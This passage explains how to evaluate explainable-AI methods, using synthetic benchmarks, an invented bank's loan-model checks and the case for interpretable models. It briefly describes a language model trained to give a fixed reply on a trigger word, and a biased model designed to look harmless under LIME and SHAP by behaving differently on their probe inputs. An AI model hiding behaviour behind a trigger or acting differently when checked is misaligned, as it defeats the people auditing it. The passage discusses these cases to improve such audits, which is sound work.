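Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained ordinary models on artificial data. Their image test used silhouettes of invented birds. The training data included birds without wings or a beak, so removing a part didn't give the model an unfamiliar input. They scored how well each explanation matched the true effect of removing each part, with 1 as a perfect match. No method scored above 0.38 on the images or 0.53 on time series, and they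 concluded that none was consistently faithful.

The gradient method clearly won their test on tabular data, scoring 0.98 against 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.60 for Kernel SHAP, but much of that result came from how the test defined true importance. The data have three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's true importance is the change in the model's output when the feature falls by one step, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP instead compare each feature with a reference value of zero. The formula behind the data contains sin(πx/2), which is nearly flat at x = 1, so a feature with that value has almost no importance by the one-step definition, although it contributes its full weight compared with zero. A low score in this test may therefore mean only that a method measures a different kind of importance.

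Planting a known signal in the data brings the test closer to real use. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then measured how much of the attribution each explanation method gave to that word. For a version of the model that responded reliably, removing one word at a time gave the trigger word 100% of the attribution, compared with 67% for Shapley value sampling, 37% for LIME and 14% for Kernel SHAP. For a version that responded less reliably, no method gave it more than 8%. Anyone who plants a signal should therefore check that the model uses it before blaming the explanation method.

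Failing a simple test counts against a method if the test uses the method's own definition of importance. If SHAP can't find the only feature that a model uses, a bank has no reason to trust it with 300 features. An artificial model can still make the test unfair. Gradient methods made larger errors on the hand-written conflicting network than on networks trained on the same task, perhaps because the hand-written one blocks the gradient at a single point.

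Passing a test on artificial data is much weaker evidence than failing one. Artificial features are usually few and independent, and the correct explanation is often a single word or column. Lee and colleagues and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues both acknowledge that success on such data may not carry over to real applications. A team should use these tests to reject methods, then choose among the rest using its own data.

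### Checking the calculation

The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort. They use an invented bank with invented figures. The bank has 60,000 past loans with 80 features, and 5% of the borrowers defaulted. A neural network predicts a 17% risk of default for one applicant, and Kernel SHAP divides the 12-point difference between this prediction and the base value of 5% among the features. The table shows five of her SHAP values in percentage points. The values of the other 75 features add up to about zero.

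| Invented example | Debt | Late payments | Income | Credit score | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original explanation | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| New random seed | 5.8 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| New background sample | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ages in ten-year bands | 5.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Retrained network | 5.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Random weights | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

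**New seeds.** The bank explains the same 200 loans five times, changing only the seed. Across all pairs of runs, a feature's attribution differs by less than 0.4 points in 95% of cases, so the bank uses 0.4 points as its noise limit. Debt clearly has the largest attribution for the applicant. Income, credit score and age are too close together to rank, and their order changes in the second run. If the noise is too large for the intended use, the bank needs more samples.

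**New background data and encodings.** Next, the bank keeps the seed fixed and draws another 100 background rows from the same population. The value for debt falls by 0.9 points, more than twice the noise limit, so 100 rows are too few. With 1,600 rows, such differences should shrink to about a quarter of their size. The bank then groups ages into bands, and the value for age rises by 0.7 points. This change exceeds the noise limit but isn't necessarily an error, because the network received a different input. The bank should avoid comparing charts that use different encodings.

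The idea of a noise limit comes from Patel's binning experiment, in which most of LIME's apparent changes were no larger than the differences between repeated runs.

### Checking the dependence on the model

The bank trains ten more networks on random resamples of the loans. They are about equally accurate, but late payments get anywhere from 0.8 to 3.2 points for this applicant, and the credit score gets more points whenever late payments get fewer. Their sum stays between 3.8 and 4.3. The bank can tell her that her payment history raised her predicted risk, but it shouldn't rely much on how the points are split between the two columns. The networks belong to a Rashomon set, a group of about equally accurate models that can use the inputs differently, so an explanation that is faithful to each network has to vary. A bank comparing the stability of two types of model should use more than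 one explanation method, because Elangovan and Ting found that which network was more stable could depend on the method.

The **random-weights check**, which Adebayo and co-authors introduced in 2018, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time, and explains the same cases again. An explanation that hardly changes can't depend on what the network learned. In the bank's test, Kernel SHAP's values fall almost to zero and their order changes, so it passes. Another tool lists the features on which an applicant differs most from the average. It puts debt first with both the trained and the random weights, so the bank rejects it.

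Tree-based models have no weights to randomize, but a team can shuffle the outcomes in the training data and train a new model. The randomization check can be slow for large image networks. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses 1,000 images for its faithfulness scores but only 100 for this check. Passing the check shows that the explanation depends on the model, but does not show that the explanation is correct.

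The bank plants a shortcut by adding a meaningless column called "form version" to a copy of its data. It assigns version B to 90% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers, then retrains the network. It changes the version on test loans and confirms that the predictions move. Kernel SHAP ranks the column first for 93% of version B loans, and LIME does so for 71%. In a comparison network trained with randomly assigned versions, Kernel SHAP places the column in the top five for 1% of loans and LIME for 12%. LIME therefore misses the shortcut more often and raises more false alarms.

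Failing this test is serious because a single column with a strong effect is easy to find. To make the test harder, the bank removes the column and shifts ten existing features slightly for defaulters. For 70% of loans, Kernel SHAP's top five features include none of the ten. The bank also gives a set of charts to a colleague who doesn't know about the planted column. In the study of planted shortcuts by Adebayo and colleagues, people who weren't warned seldom rejected the faulty model.

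These checks can also fail if someone designed the model to pass them. Patel cites work by Slack and co-authors in which a biased model appeared harmless in LIME and SHAP explanations because it behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that both methods create. A bank that buys a model from a supplier should also test it on real cases.

### Checking the use

The bank randomly assigns loans from its manual review queue to three groups. Loan officers see only the score for loans in the first group, the score with a real explanation in the second, and the score with randomly chosen features, like the placebos in the fraud study, in the third. The bank runs all three groups at the same time, so practice and tiredness affect them equally.

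The bank needs about 1,440 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if each officer makes many of the decisions, because one person's decisions resemble each other. The fraud studies had only 200 to 500 decisions per condition.

With 1,500 decisions per group, the officers are right in 80.1% of cases with the score alone, 81.5% with real explanations and 81.3% with random ones. The difference between real and random explanations is 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The bank therefore has no evidence that the content of the explanations helps, although it can't rule out a gain of two or three points. The bank should also compare how much money each group's mistakes lose, as the second fraud study did.

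**New data.** A year later, the bank repeats the checks on new applicants, using the same network. It also replaces each applicant's three highest-ranked features with background values and measures how far the predicted risk moves. For the old applicants, the average change was 7.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for three random features. For the new applicants, it is 7.9 points, compared with 5.1. Although the change for the highest-ranked features has grown, the gap between them and random features has shrunk from 6.0 to 2.8 points, so the bank can no longer rely on last year's approval of the method. It should look for the cause in the new applicants' data and use their outcomes, once known, to check whether the network is still accurate.

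### Models simple enough to read

Some of these checks are unnecessary for a model that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues for using such models in high-stakes decisions. She reasons that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes the common belief that simpler models are less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns.

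One of her examples is a list of three rules based on the Florida records behind the COMPAS dataset. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as the commercial COMPAS score, and anybody can check which rule applied to a defendant.

The models that Krishna and colleagues trained offer another comparison. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, is the easiest of the four to interpret.

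| Test accuracy | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (predicting the commercial score's risk group) | 84% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| German Credit | 74% | 69% | 75% | 70% |

On German Credit, the random forest beat logistic regression by about two loans out of 200. These results support Rudin, but they come from two small teaching datasets, and a complex model may gain more from a million rows with many interactions. A bank can compare the two models on its own data before deciding whether it needs the complex one.

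This choice isn't available for many image and language tasks. A pixel or a word piece means little without its surroundings, so a short list of rules can't describe a tumour or the meaning of a sentence. The patch-based X-ray network mentioned earlier shows how much each patch contributes, but people still can't tell how it scores a patch.

Models trained on tables can also be readable in principle but hard to interpret in practice. If the invented bank fits a logistic regression to all 80 features and gives each category its own column, the model might have 300 coefficients. Each describes the effect of one column while the others stay fixed, but correlated columns rarely change alone. When the bank retrains the model, late payments and credit score may still switch which has the larger coefficient, and a suppressor variable can still get a large weight. The bank could restrict the model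 to ten features, but would then have to choose between columns that carry nearly the same information.

People can see how a readable model calculates its output, but they don't necessarily use it well. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes. A bank that switches to a readable model can skip the checks for sampling noise and random weights, but it still needs to retrain the model, test it with loan officers and repeat both when its applicants change.
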